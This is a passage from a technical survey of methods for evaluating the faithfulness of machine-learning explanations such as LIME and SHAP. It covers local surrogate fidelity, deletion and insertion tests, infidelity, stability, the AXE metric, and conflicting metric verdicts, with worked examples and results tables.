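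The data shift is built into LIME's sampling, because its copies of a document contain only that document's words, while other documents also contain other words. The rejection rate rises with n largely because a statistical test detects a given difference more easily in a larger sample. Rahnama and Boström also report that the divergence between the samples grows with n. On ImageNet, however, it grows almost exactly in proportion to n, from 6.56 with 50 copies to 65.32 with 500. This suggests that the statistic scales with the sample size, not that the distributions move further apart.

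The label shift is more informative because it means the black box responds differently to the copies than to similar real documents. But LIME depends on the outputs changing when it deletes words, because it estimates each word's effect from those changes.

On the switch function, an explanation can be good despite both shifts and poor without either. With a flip probability of 0.1, the inputs cluster around (1, 0, 1) and the model outputs 1 for 82% of them, compared with 50% in the data. The weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 still closely match the effects of the flips. With a flip probability of 0.5, the neighbourhood has the same distribution as the data, so neither shift occurs, but the surrogate does not capture the switch at all.

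A shift still matters because the classifier never learned from half-deleted documents, so its outputs for them may be erratic. A surrogate that fits those outputs may not describe how the model treats real documents. An evaluator has to measure fidelity on real inputs to find out whether fidelity on the copies carries over.

Rahnama and Boström compared the shift with fidelity, which they defined as 1/(1 + |f − g|), where f and g are the outputs of the black box and the surrogate for the class in question. They conclude that shift and fidelity are negatively correlated in some cases, and consider the fidelity on the newsgroup posts not much better than random. The second claim is hard to judge on this scale, because two probabilities as far apart as possible still score 0.5, and two drawn uniformly at random score 0.77 on average.

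In a later blog post about the study, Rahnama says the results cast doubt on whether LIME's explanations contain any information about the instance's vicinity. The tests can't support that claim, because they compare inputs and outputs, not explanations. Rahnama and Boström suggest drawing the surrogate's inputs from nearby training instances, but this remedy also has a drawback. In a switch dataset with 1,000 copies of each input, the nearest neighbours of (1, 0, 1) are all copies of (1, 0, 1), and a surrogate fitted to them would learn nothing about any feature.

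### Fidelity close to the instance

Many studies score a local surrogate on samples from the same neighbourhood distribution they fitted it to. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which explains predictions of buildings' energy use, measures each explanation's fidelity as R² on the perturbed copies of the instance that LIME generates. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also scores surrogates on perturbed samples around the instance.

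Laugel and colleagues defined local fidelity as the surrogate's accuracy in imitating the black box on inputs drawn evenly from a sphere around the instance, and they chose the sphere only after fitting the surrogate. Their first example was a random forest trained on the "half-moons" dataset, two interlocking crescents of points. For three instances, LIME's fidelity was much worse in small spheres than in large ones. LIME's straight boundaries had similar slopes at all three, although the forest's boundary ran in different directions there, so LIME had apparently approximated the forest's overall shape.

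*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) presents a related example in which LIME and SHAP each give a feature an attribution whose size does not change with the instance's distance from the decision boundary.

Laugel and colleagues address the problem by finding the nearest point where the black box's prediction changes and sampling around it instead of around the instance. They compared this method with LIME at its default width and at a width tuned for each dataset. The table gives average local fidelity in small spheres.

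| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width brought little improvement outside the half-moons, so the centre of the sample seems to matter more than its spread. If the sphere used for evaluation does not reach the boundary, the black box gives the same answer everywhere in it. A surrogate that always gives that answer then has perfect accuracy without explaining anything.

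*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured how much an average over a neighbourhood can hide. Burger trained a neural network on 2,000 half-moon points and picked 50 locations where its predicted probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each location, Burger drew 3,000 inputs from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs. Each regression's score was the average squared difference between its probabilities and the network's on another 4,500 inputs from the same distribution.

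| Distance from the explained point | Share of test inputs | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All inputs | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The disagreement near the explained point was twice the overall figure, and at the point itself the two probabilities differed by 0.19 on average. The overall score is a correct average, but more than three quarters of its inputs come from the region that matters least for understanding this one prediction.

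Target-Model Skill compares the surrogate with a simple reference predictor:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's squared disagreement with the black box) / (reference's squared disagreement with the black box)

Burger's reference always predicts the black box's average probability over the fitting inputs. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse than the reference. If the reference were the average over the evaluation inputs, the formula would be R². On the switch function, where the reference is 0.5, the surrogate x1 + x3 − 1 has a skill of 1 over the instance and its three flips, but −2 over all eight inputs.

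The comparison with a reference matters because a black box's output varies less in a small region, which makes almost any surrogate look accurate. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, scored surrogates by their root mean squared error on 50,000 new inputs from the same kind of neighbourhood. For a neural network trained on wine data, LIME's error was 0.064 at a kernel width of 0.1 and 0.811 at a width of 4. These errors are useful for comparing methods at the same width, and a surrogate made of several linear pieces usually did best. But a constant prediction might have done almost as well as LIME at a width of 0.1, so the low error there is not by itself evidence of a good explanation.

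Burger's explained points all lie on the decision boundary, where the network's output changes quickly, so the gap between near and far fidelity may be smaller for points elsewhere. The fitting distribution's standard deviation of 1 is also large for a dataset about three units wide. A narrower distribution might well have produced better surrogates near the explained points, but detecting this would require a separate fidelity score for that region.

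### Inputs that cannot exist

A neighbourhood can also contain inputs that could not occur in reality. Burger tested this on census records with five numerical features: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 altered records by adding normally distributed noise. Of these, 72.9% broke a physical constraint, usually because a capital gain or loss was negative. Most people have neither gains nor losses, and noise centred on zero is negative half the time, so at least one of the two values becomes negative in about 75% of the records generated from these people.

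Preserving the correlations between columns did not help, and 73.2% of records violated a constraint. Resampling whole records from the 150 most similar people produced no violations. In a different test, LIME's own sampler violated a constraint in only 0.2% of records, but the only numerical features in that test were age and working hours.

Perturbing correlated features independently can also produce records that are possible but very unusual. In a breast cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger perturbed them independently, 66.4% of the new pairs were unusual relative to the real data, compared with 11.7% when the noise preserved the correlation. For two weakly correlated features, both rates were about 7%.

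Burger stresses that impossible or unusual inputs do not prove that a surrogate is inaccurate. They can even be necessary. When x4 copies x1 in the switch data, the surrogates x1 + x3 − 1 and x4 + x3 − 1 agree on every real row. Only an input where x1 and x4 differ, which never occurs in the data, can show whether the black box uses x1 or x4. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how the model behaves on plausible cases.

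### Equal fidelity with different coefficients

Exact copies are an extreme case, but on ordinary data too, surrogates can have nearly equal fidelity and different coefficients. Burger trained a random forest on six features of the census records and explained its predictions for 250 people. Burger kept LIME's fitting procedure the same but varied the neighbourhood. The reference neighbourhood was 1,500 records resampled from the 150 most similar people. Other versions shuffled some or all of its columns, which breaks the links between features but keeps the values in each column. For each explained person, Burger scored every surrogate on the same 50 closest real people, none of whom had been used in fitting.

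| Neighbourhood | Squared disagreement on real people | Top feature differs from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled records (reference) | 0.00642 | – |
| Second draw of resampled records | 0.00642 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.00641 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.00658 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.00656 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.01718 | 90.0% |

Shuffling all the columns changed the most important feature for one person in five, but disagreement with the forest barely changed. Some of those feature changes are sampling noise, since a second draw from the same records changed the top feature for 8% of people. LIME's own sampler changed the top feature for nine people in ten and nearly tripled the disagreement. It differs from the other versions in several ways, so the experiment does not show which difference caused these results.

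Correlated features are a common cause of the pattern. *φ-Table* (2025) explains that a surrogate can then fit well even though its coefficients change from sample to sample, and that a surrogate with stable coefficients can still capture little of the model. In a black box with interactions, two sets of coefficients may also describe different aspects of its behaviour, so Burger does not assume that either is wrong.

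Seppäläinen and colleagues found a similar redundancy among whole surrogates. They generated hundreds of local surrogates for each dataset, then looked for a small subset that could replace them. On several datasets, five surrogates imitated the black box on new instances about as well as 500. Many of the others were evidently interchangeable as predictors, even if a user would have read them as different explanations. For census data, a single linear model for the whole population did better on new instances than the full sets of local surrogates. That comparison partly tests the rule used to assign surrogates to new instances, which may have produced poor matches.

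High fidelity is better evidence for a surrogate's predictions within the evaluation distribution than for the individual scores that a user reads. To check those scores, an evaluator would at least have to refit the surrogate several times and see whether they change.

### Agreement at the explained instance

Comparing the surrogate with the black box only at the explained instance would avoid having to choose a neighbourhood, but agreement there is not evidence about the explanation if the method guarantees it. Some methods, including SHAP, guarantee it by construction, and Koriche and colleagues require it of every surrogate, a condition they call anchoring.

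The table compares four surrogates for the switch function at (1, 0, 1). The SHAP surrogate is −0.25 + 0.75 · x1 + 0.25 · x2 + 0.5 · x3. Each feature's weight is its SHAP score divided by the difference between the feature's value and its mean.

| Surrogate | Error at the instance | Mean squared error, instance and three flips | Mean squared error, all eight inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x3 − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
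| SHAP | 0 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 1 − x2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 · x1 + 0.5 · x2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The surrogate 1 − x2 matches the black box exactly at the instance, but it gives all the weight to the one feature whose flip has no effect on the black box's output, and it is wrong after flipping any one feature. A fidelity score computed only at the instance would rate it above the least-squares fit in the last row.

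A local surrogate should still match the prediction it explains. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their anchored surrogates, and they attributed this to the fact that LIME's surrogate does not have to match that prediction. They prefer to measure the relevance error, which considers only the inputs to which the surrogate gives the same output as it gives the explained instance. It measures how far the black box's outputs for these inputs differ from the explained prediction. For the surrogate x1 + x3 − 1, these inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The black box outputs 1 for both, so the relevance error is zero, however large the neighbourhood. For the surrogate 1 − x2, they are the four inputs with x2 = 0, and the black box's output differs from the explained prediction for three of them.

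Computing the relevance error can be very hard, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error instead. They prove that the relevance error is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times the fidelity error, where k is the number of features in the surrogate. With four features, that factor is 16 when all inputs are equally likely (σ = 0) and 1.7 when σ = 2. In their experiments, the anchored surrogates had consistently lower relevance errors than LIME, but the comparison favours their method because it was designed to keep this error low.

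*To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduces LEAF, a software framework that reports several measures side by side because each of them misses something. It computes four for any local linear explanation:

- Local fidelity is the agreement between surrogate and black box on LIME-style perturbed inputs, expressed as an F1-score.
- Local concordance is 1 − |f(x) − g(x)| at the explained instance, or 0 if the difference exceeds 1, using only the K features that the user gets to see.
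- Reiteration similarity is the average overlap between the sets of selected features when the method explains the same instance repeatedly.
- Prescriptivity tests the surrogate as advice. LEAF moves the instance to the nearest point where the surrogate's output is 0.5 and measures how close the black box's output is to 0.5 there.

Limiting the explanation to K features makes agreement at the instance less trivial, since SHAP guarantees a perfect match only when it keeps every feature. On the switch function, keeping just x1 and x3 gives 1/2 + 3/8 + 1/4 = 9/8 instead of 1, so the concordance is 0.875. The loss comes from leaving out x2, which flipping had shown to be irrelevant at this instance. Concordance therefore measures how close SHAP's sum over the kept features is to its full sum, and a method can score lower for omitting a feature that an evaluator might want omitted.

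In one example, LEAF compared LIME and SHAP on a random forest that predicts whether someone often consumes caffeine, with each explanation showing four of the ten features. LIME had the higher local fidelity, at 0.762 against 0.375, while SHAP had the higher concordance, at 0.949 against 0.78. SHAP also selected the same features every time, and its explanations were more useful for changing the prediction. LEAF warns that local fidelity may be biased towards LIME, which minimises its error on this kind of neighbourhood. SHAP was less stable on datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, where it had to estimate its scores from samples and its explanations varied from run to run.

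Prescriptivity avoids rewarding either method for its own fitting target because it tests the black box on an input that the explanation identifies. In another example, a network estimated a patient's heart risk at 0.81. LEAF changed the three features that SHAP had selected, including lowering systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, and the network's output fell to about 0.49, almost exactly where the surrogate had placed the boundary. This result confirms the surrogate in one direction only and doesn't show whether the treatment would help the patient. Prescriptivity also requires a surrogate that can make predictions. Many explanations consist only of scores, which an evaluator has to compare directly with changes in the model's output, as the infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues does.

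## Tests that change the input and query the original model

An evaluator who has only feature scores can still check them by changing the input. If an explanation ranks a feature highly, replacing that feature's value should change the black box's output, while replacing a low-ranked feature's value should change it little. Unlike ROAR and LOCO, these tests don't require training another model. The evaluator alters one instance and queries the original black box again, and so can evaluate each explanation separately.

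### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features in the order in which the explanation ranks them.

1. Record the black box's output for the unaltered instance. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of the predicted class, and the evaluator follows the same class throughout.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with a baseline value, such as its mean in the dataset.
3. Query the black box, replace the next feature, and continue until none is left.
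4. Plot the output against the number of features removed and compute the area under the curve. A smaller area is better, because it means the output fell early.

An insertion test reverses the deletion test by starting from a baseline input and restoring the features, highest-ranked first, so a larger area under the curve is better. In the version that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced for images, deletion sets pixels to zero and insertion starts from a blurred copy of the picture (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

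As an example of a deletion score, take the linear model f = 2·x1 + 5·x2 + x3, where every feature has a mean of 1, and the instance (4, 1, 3). The output is 16, and it is 8 when all three features are at their means. Replacing x1 with its mean lowers the output by 6, and replacing x3 lowers it by 2. Replacing x2 has no effect because x2 is already at its mean. If an explanation ranks the features x1, x3, x2, replacing them in that order takes the output from 16 to 10, then to 8, where it stays. The three segments of the curve have average heights of 13, 9 and 8, so the deletion score, which is the area under the curve divided by the number of features, is 10.

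| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By effect of replacement: x1, x3, x2 | 16, 10, 8, 8 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| By coefficient: x2, x1, x3 | 16, 16, 10, 8 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| Worst order: x2, x3, x1 | 16, 16, 14, 8 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| Average of all six orders | – | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The two areas in each row add up to 24, so insertion adds no information here. This holds for any model without interactions between features, provided both tests use the same baseline.

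The ranking by coefficient does worse than a random order, even though the coefficients describe the model completely. This happens because x2 has the largest coefficient but is at its baseline value in this instance. Akhavan Rahnama considers it a general fault that a feature close to its average gets a score near zero by default. Zero is a reasonable score for x2 if the explanation is meant to show why the output is 16 and not 8, since the value of x2 does not distinguish this instance from an average one, but it is a bad score if the explanation is meant to show what would happen if x2 changed.

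One variant of the test, which Akhavan Rahnama calls Importance by Deletion, replaces the top K features at once and divides by the distance moved:

|f(x′) − f(x)| / |x′ − x|

where x′ is the altered instance. For a single feature of a linear model, this gives the absolute coefficient, which is 6/3 = 2 for x1 and 2/2 = 1 for x3. For x2 it gives zero divided by zero.

Choosing a different baseline only changes which errors the test misses. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) describes the same fault in explanations. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives dark pixels no credit, even when the picture is of a dark object. A deletion test that blacks out pixels cannot detect this error, because blacking out a black pixel changes nothing.

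A deletion area also has no threshold that separates good explanations from bad ones. In the example, 10 is the best possible score, but an evaluator has to score all six orders to know this. With 20 features, there would be more than two quintillion orders to score. An evaluator can still estimate the average score for random rankings and use it as a minimum standard, but it doesn't show what the best possible score is. Akhavan Rahnama adds that the scale of these scores can differ enormously between datasets, and between two models trained on the same dataset.

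### Correcting for the direction of the change

The coefficients in the example scored poorly, and *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. The study tested seven explanation methods on 8,290 credit records and on photographs of skin lesions, with a linear model and a neural network for each dataset. Its standard deletion test, Prediction Change, compares removing the highest-ranked features first with removing them last. The gradient of a linear model consists of exactly its coefficients, yet on the linear models the gradient scored only slightly better than random numbers.

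They trace this to a difference in what the methods measure. Integrated Gradients and SHAP measure how far each feature's difference from a baseline moved the output. The gradient measures how the output would respond to a small increase in each feature. Deletion moves features to a baseline, so it favours methods of the first kind. Iselborn and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that Integrated Gradients gets the best possible score on a linear model.

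Direction is part of the problem. Suppose x1 in the example were −2 instead of 4. Replacing it with its mean would raise it by 3, and the output would rise by 6. A positive coefficient correctly predicts this rise, but the test expects the removal of an important feature to lower the output, so it counts the rise against the explanation. Directed Prediction Change corrects the sign at each step t:

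DPC_t = sign(a_i) · sign(d_i) · (change in output at step t)

where a_i is the feature's score and d_i is the direction in which the replacement moved the feature. The product is positive whenever the output moved in the direction that the score implied.

To check the correction, Iselborn and colleagues removed the final multiplication from Integrated Gradients, which makes its scores closer to a gradient. These versions consistently scored lower on the older test. They did better on the directed test, with a larger improvement on the credit records than on the photographs. But the directed test does not correct for distance. At the original instance (4, 1, 3), no feature is below its mean, so the signs change nothing important and the ranking by coefficient still puts a feature with no effect first.

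### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations of text classifiers are simply a set of words, called a rationale, without scores. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for them. With R for the rationale,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

where f is the probability of the predicted class. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the prediction depended on the removed words. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the selected words were enough to support the prediction. If an explanation does have scores, the evaluator can take the highest-scoring words as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

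The two measures can behave differently on the switch function. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1, and only flipping x1 changes it. The table uses 0 as the baseline value.

| Selected features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 |

x1 is a perfect explanation and x2 is worthless when measured by comprehensiveness, but the ranking reverses under sufficiency. Keeping only x2 sets the switch, x3, to 0, so the function returns x2, which is 1. Setting x3 to its baseline value of 0 flips the switch instead of removing it. For the same reason, adding x3 to x1 reduces comprehensiveness from 1 to 0, because the function returns x2 when both are removed and the output is still 1.

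Only the selection of x1 and x2 has two perfect scores in the table. It is a defensible explanation, since the output must be 1 when both are 1, whatever the switch's value. But it leaves out the switch, which determines which of the two features the function copied.

For tables of numbers, Agarwal and colleagues add random noise instead of deleting values. Their Prediction Gap on Important features (PGI) is the average absolute change in the model's output after adding noise to the top-ranked features, and should be large. The same measure for the remaining features (PGU) should be small.

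### Infidelity

Deletion curves depend only on the order of the features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a measure that also tests the sizes of the scores. The evaluator draws a random change I, subtracts it from the instance x, and compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that occurs:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

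Here φ is the list of scores, I · φ multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds the results, and E is the average over the random changes. An infidelity of zero means that the scores predicted every change in the model's output exactly.

Infidelity is an average squared error at a single instance and requires only scores. The fidelity used in rule extraction counts agreements between two models over a population. Despite their names, the two are not opposites, so a tree with 90% fidelity does not have an infidelity of 10%. Akhavan Rahnama also warns against confusing them.

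Infidelity is much closer to the fidelity of a local surrogate. Rearranging its formula gives the mean squared error of the linear surrogate g(z) = f(x) + φ · (z − x), which has the scores as its weights and agrees with the black box at x. Infidelity therefore depends on the neighbourhood in the same way as surrogate fidelity. On the switch function at (1, 0, 1), the scores (1, 0, 1) have lower infidelity than the weights of the SHAP surrogate when the random changes are single flips, but higher infidelity when the changes lead equally often to all eight inputs.

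Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known explanations are optimal for different choices of I. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time. Shapley values are optimal when random subsets of features are set to zero, with the right weights for subsets of different sizes. When I is always the full difference between the instance and one baseline, any explanation whose predicted contributions add up to the change in output is optimal, however it divides that change among the features. They present this as a strength, because a new choice of I yields a new explanation method. But it also means that the choice of I can determine which existing method scores best in a comparison.

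Infidelity also depends on the units of the scores. The formula multiplies each score by a change in the feature, so the scores must be per unit of change. SHAP's scores are contributions relative to an average, so an evaluator has to convert them first. Without the conversion, SHAP's raw scores of 3/8, −1/8 and 1/4 give an infidelity of 0.32 on the three single flips instead of 0.125, though the explanation is the same. Yeh and colleagues say that explanations of these two types should be compared separately.

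Estimating the average takes many queries. Iselborn and colleagues used 640 model evaluations for infidelity and 40 for Directed Prediction Change, which cut the median running time on the skin images from 5,714 seconds to 577. Their measure also involves no random sampling, so repeating it gives the same result. It uses only the order and signs of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would change infidelity but not Directed Prediction Change. Their claim that it measures the same property as infidelity with small random changes is therefore too strong.

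### Stability under small changes

Another group of tests compares explanations of neighbouring inputs. Akhavan Rahnama describes continuity, which is the largest ratio

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all inputs x′ within a small distance of the instance x. A low value means that small changes to the input change the explanation little. Yeh and colleagues use a similar measure, max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the explanation within a given radius, without dividing by the distance.

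Both measure stability rather than faithfulness, because neither compares the explanation with the black box's output. Yeh and colleagues point out that a method returning the same scores for every input is perfectly stable.

Conversely, a faithful explanation can be very unstable near a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Suppose x3 in the switch function can take any value from 0 to 1, and the function copies x1 when x3 is above 0.5 and x2 otherwise. At (1, 0, 0.51) the output is 1 and small changes to the input affect it only through x1, so the correct gradient is (1, 0, 0). At (1, 0, 0.49) the output is 0 and the correct gradient is (0, 1, 0). The explanations are 1.41 apart and the inputs are 0.02 apart, so the ratio of the two distances is about 71. This ratio grows without limit as the inputs approach the boundary from opposite sides.

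Akhavan Rahnama gives a similar example as another case of the blame problem, in which the evaluator blames the explanation for an abrupt change in the model. Allowing an explanation to change whenever the output changes would not fully solve this. The output is 1 at both (1, 1, 0.51) and (1, 1, 0.49), but the function copies a different feature at each point, so a faithful explanation has to change.

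Instability can still come from a real defect in the explanation method, such as sampling noise in LIME. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, usually reduced infidelity as well as sensitivity. But at the boundary of the switch, the average would be about (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is wrong on both sides. Continuity is worth reporting alongside a measure of faithfulness, but a bad value is a reason to examine the model before rejecting the explanation.

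### Inputs unlike the training data

Akhavan Rahnama's main example of the blame problem is a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, which a ResNet classifies correctly. LIME gives high scores to the regions that cover the bird's body. When an evaluator removes those regions, the network still predicts a bird, so LIME gets a poor deletion score. Akhavan Rahnama argues that LIME was right and that the network was at fault because it was an "inaccurate oracle".

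However, the output for the altered picture is still the model's behaviour. If the network recognises a bird without the body, the body was not necessary, and an explanation that marks it as necessary is wrong about the network. The example assumes that the body is the correct answer, apparently because a person would look there, but matching a person's judgement makes an explanation plausible, not faithful. Shanklin and colleagues reconstructed eight common metrics, including the ones above, and found that all of them use the model's outputs at the original and altered inputs as the standard for judging an explanation.

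LIME may still have been partly right. If the network can recognise the bird either from its body or from the branch and leaves around it, the body is enough but not necessary. The body would then score badly on comprehensiveness and well on sufficiency, and its deletion score would be poor because deletion tests whether the body is necessary, not whether it is enough.

The test is also limited because it measures the network's output on the altered picture, while LIME was explaining the output on the intact one. The network may respond to the grey hole itself, since the training images had no such holes. ROAR's results suggest that such effects can be large, because retraining recovered most of the accuracy that the original network lost under random deletion.

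A developer can also exploit the difference between real and altered inputs. In an attack known as fairwashing, the developer builds a model that discriminates against real people but uses harmless features on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explanation names a harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues tested whether evaluation metrics would expose this, using ten combinations of dataset and attack with data on credit, reoffending and crime. They checked whether each metric gave better scores to explanations that named the protected feature, sex or race, than to explanations that named the harmless features.

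PGI failed in three of the ten cases and PGU in seven. On the German Credit data, with a model built to fool LIME, the decoy explanation had a PGI of 0.148 and the correct one 0.032. The decoy feature probably affects the output on noisy records, so PGI measured real behaviour of the model. But applicants don't submit noisy records, and an auditor needs to know how the model behaves on real applications.

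### Tests that use only real inputs

Rawal and colleagues' own metric, AXE (Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), uses no artificial inputs. It measures how well an explanation's top-ranked features predict the black box's output.

1. For each instance, take the n features with the largest absolute scores in its explanation.
2. Using only those features, find the k instances in the dataset that are nearest to it.
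3. Predict the black box's output for the instance from its outputs for those neighbours.
4. Compute the share of instances for which this prediction is correct.

AXE uses the model's predictions for the neighbours, not their true labels, so it does not penalise an explanation for the model's mistakes. It identified the correct explanation in all ten fairwashing cases. In the German Credit example, the correct explanation scored 1.00 and the decoy 0.68.

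In a simpler demonstration, Rawal and colleagues drew 20,000 points in four clouds, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model predicts class 1 when the first feature is positive and ignores the second. For the point (2, 2), the nearest neighbours on the first feature all belong to class 1, so an explanation that ranks that feature first scores about 1. The nearest neighbours on the second feature come from both classes, so an explanation that ranks the second feature first scores about 0.5. PGI was zero for both explanations until the noise was large enough to push points across the boundary, and by then many of the noisy points no longer resembled the data.

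AXE also resists the label encoding that defeated the keeping version of ROAR. On the switch function with n = 1 and enough neighbours, a ranking that puts the copied feature first scores 100%. The ranking that encodes the label, by putting x1 first for an output of 1 and x2 first for an output of 0, scores 75%. The neighbours are the instances with the same value of the chosen feature, regardless of their own explanations, so the choice of feature reveals nothing about the label.

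A test that uses only real inputs may not distinguish the features a model uses from features that merely predict its output. If x4 copies x1 in every row, AXE gives both the same score, even if the black box ignores x4. Rawal and colleagues accept this limitation because they regard a good explanation as one that helps people predict the model's output.

AXE also ignores the signs of the feature scores, so it cannot settle the striking disagreement in the paper's example of the diabetes patient, which was whether the patient's body mass index counted for or against diabetes. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0 on AXE, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. The gap between SHAP and Integrated Gradients amounts to one neighbour out of five.

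Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, likewise judge explanations on inputs that occur in practice. They begin with consistency, the requirement that instances with the same explanation should have the same prediction. For an instance x with explanation e(x), it is

consistency = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x))

where x′ is a random instance from the data. Their example is a model that identifies landscapes. If it labels one picture "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra", every other picture with that explanation should also get the label "savannah".

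Their second measure, sufficiency, differs from DeYoung and colleagues' measure of the same name. It is calculated over every picture that contains a zebra, including those for which the system gives another explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree". On the switch function, "x1 = 1" has a sufficiency of 75% as an explanation of the output 1, because the output is 0 at one of the four instances where x1 = 1. Adding "x3 = 1" raises this to 100%, so including the switch improves the score.

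Both values depend on the data. If an explanation of an animal recogniser ignores marsupials, it may be adequate in North America but fail in Australia, so Dasgupta and colleagues say that people may need to reassess faithfulness wherever they use the system.

The results are less informative for feature scores. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its scores add up to the prediction minus a constant, so two instances with identical scores must have the same prediction. But a method that always gave the whole sum to x1 would be just as consistent. LIME is not perfectly consistent, because it recodes inputs as ones and zeros. Sufficiency is hard to apply to either method, because a list of scores does not define which other instances it covers. Consistency can be checked only when instances share explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that it cannot be verified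 if every instance has a unique list of scores.

### Models trained on missing features

Another solution is to change the training so that altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this a design requirement for its language model, Steerling-8B. The model is trained to reconstruct text in which a mask symbol replaces anywhere from none to all of the words. It therefore learns to treat a masked position as containing no information, and an evaluator who masks a word creates the kind of input the model was trained on.

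This removes two of the faults of deletion. The mask is a familiar input, and because no real word is equal to it, no word can already be at its baseline value. ROAD pursues the same aim with less visible replacements, and EVAL-X does so with a separate evaluator model trained on random gaps. Here, the model under examination is itself trained on the gaps.

Masking one of two words may still change nothing if either word alone is enough for the prediction. Someone who receives a finished black box also cannot use this approach. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, but that comparison covers the whole design, not just masking.

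### Opposite verdicts from different metrics

Even with a suitable way to alter inputs, the choice of metric can reverse the result of an evaluation. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness with one example. A model has four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They score three explanations, using each explanation's two highest-ranked features as the rationale.

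| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores better than the other on one metric. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but the model outputs only 1 when given just that explanation's top two features. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its output.

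The same thing happens with real networks. Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 explanation methods on three collections of photographs and two image classifiers. Two of the methods modify Integrated Gradients. Expected Gradients averages it over baselines drawn from the dataset, and Flow-IG replaces the straight line from baseline to image with a path from a generative image model. The table gives their averages on five measures of faithfulness, the last three of which are different correlations between the scores and the changes in output.

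| Measure | Expected Gradients | Flow-IG (PixelDiT) | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.174 | 0.136 | Flow-IG |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.372 | 0.335 | Expected Gradients |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.056 | 0.074 | Flow-IG |
| Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) | 0.295 | 0.277 | Expected Gradients |
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.330 | 0.369 | Flow-IG |

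A paper could present Flow-IG as the more faithful method by reporting only deletion, or as the less faithful one by reporting only insertion. Simply discarding the signs of the plain gradient also improves the insertion score from 0.244 to 0.346 but worsens the deletion score from 0.254 to 0.280.

The metrics do not always conflict. Kavak and Wachinger's own method, which averages Integrated Gradients over 16 baselines of random noise, ranked first on four of the five metrics and second on the other. This is stronger evidence than ranking first on a single metric, but all five metrics replace pixels with the same average colour, so they could share a bias.

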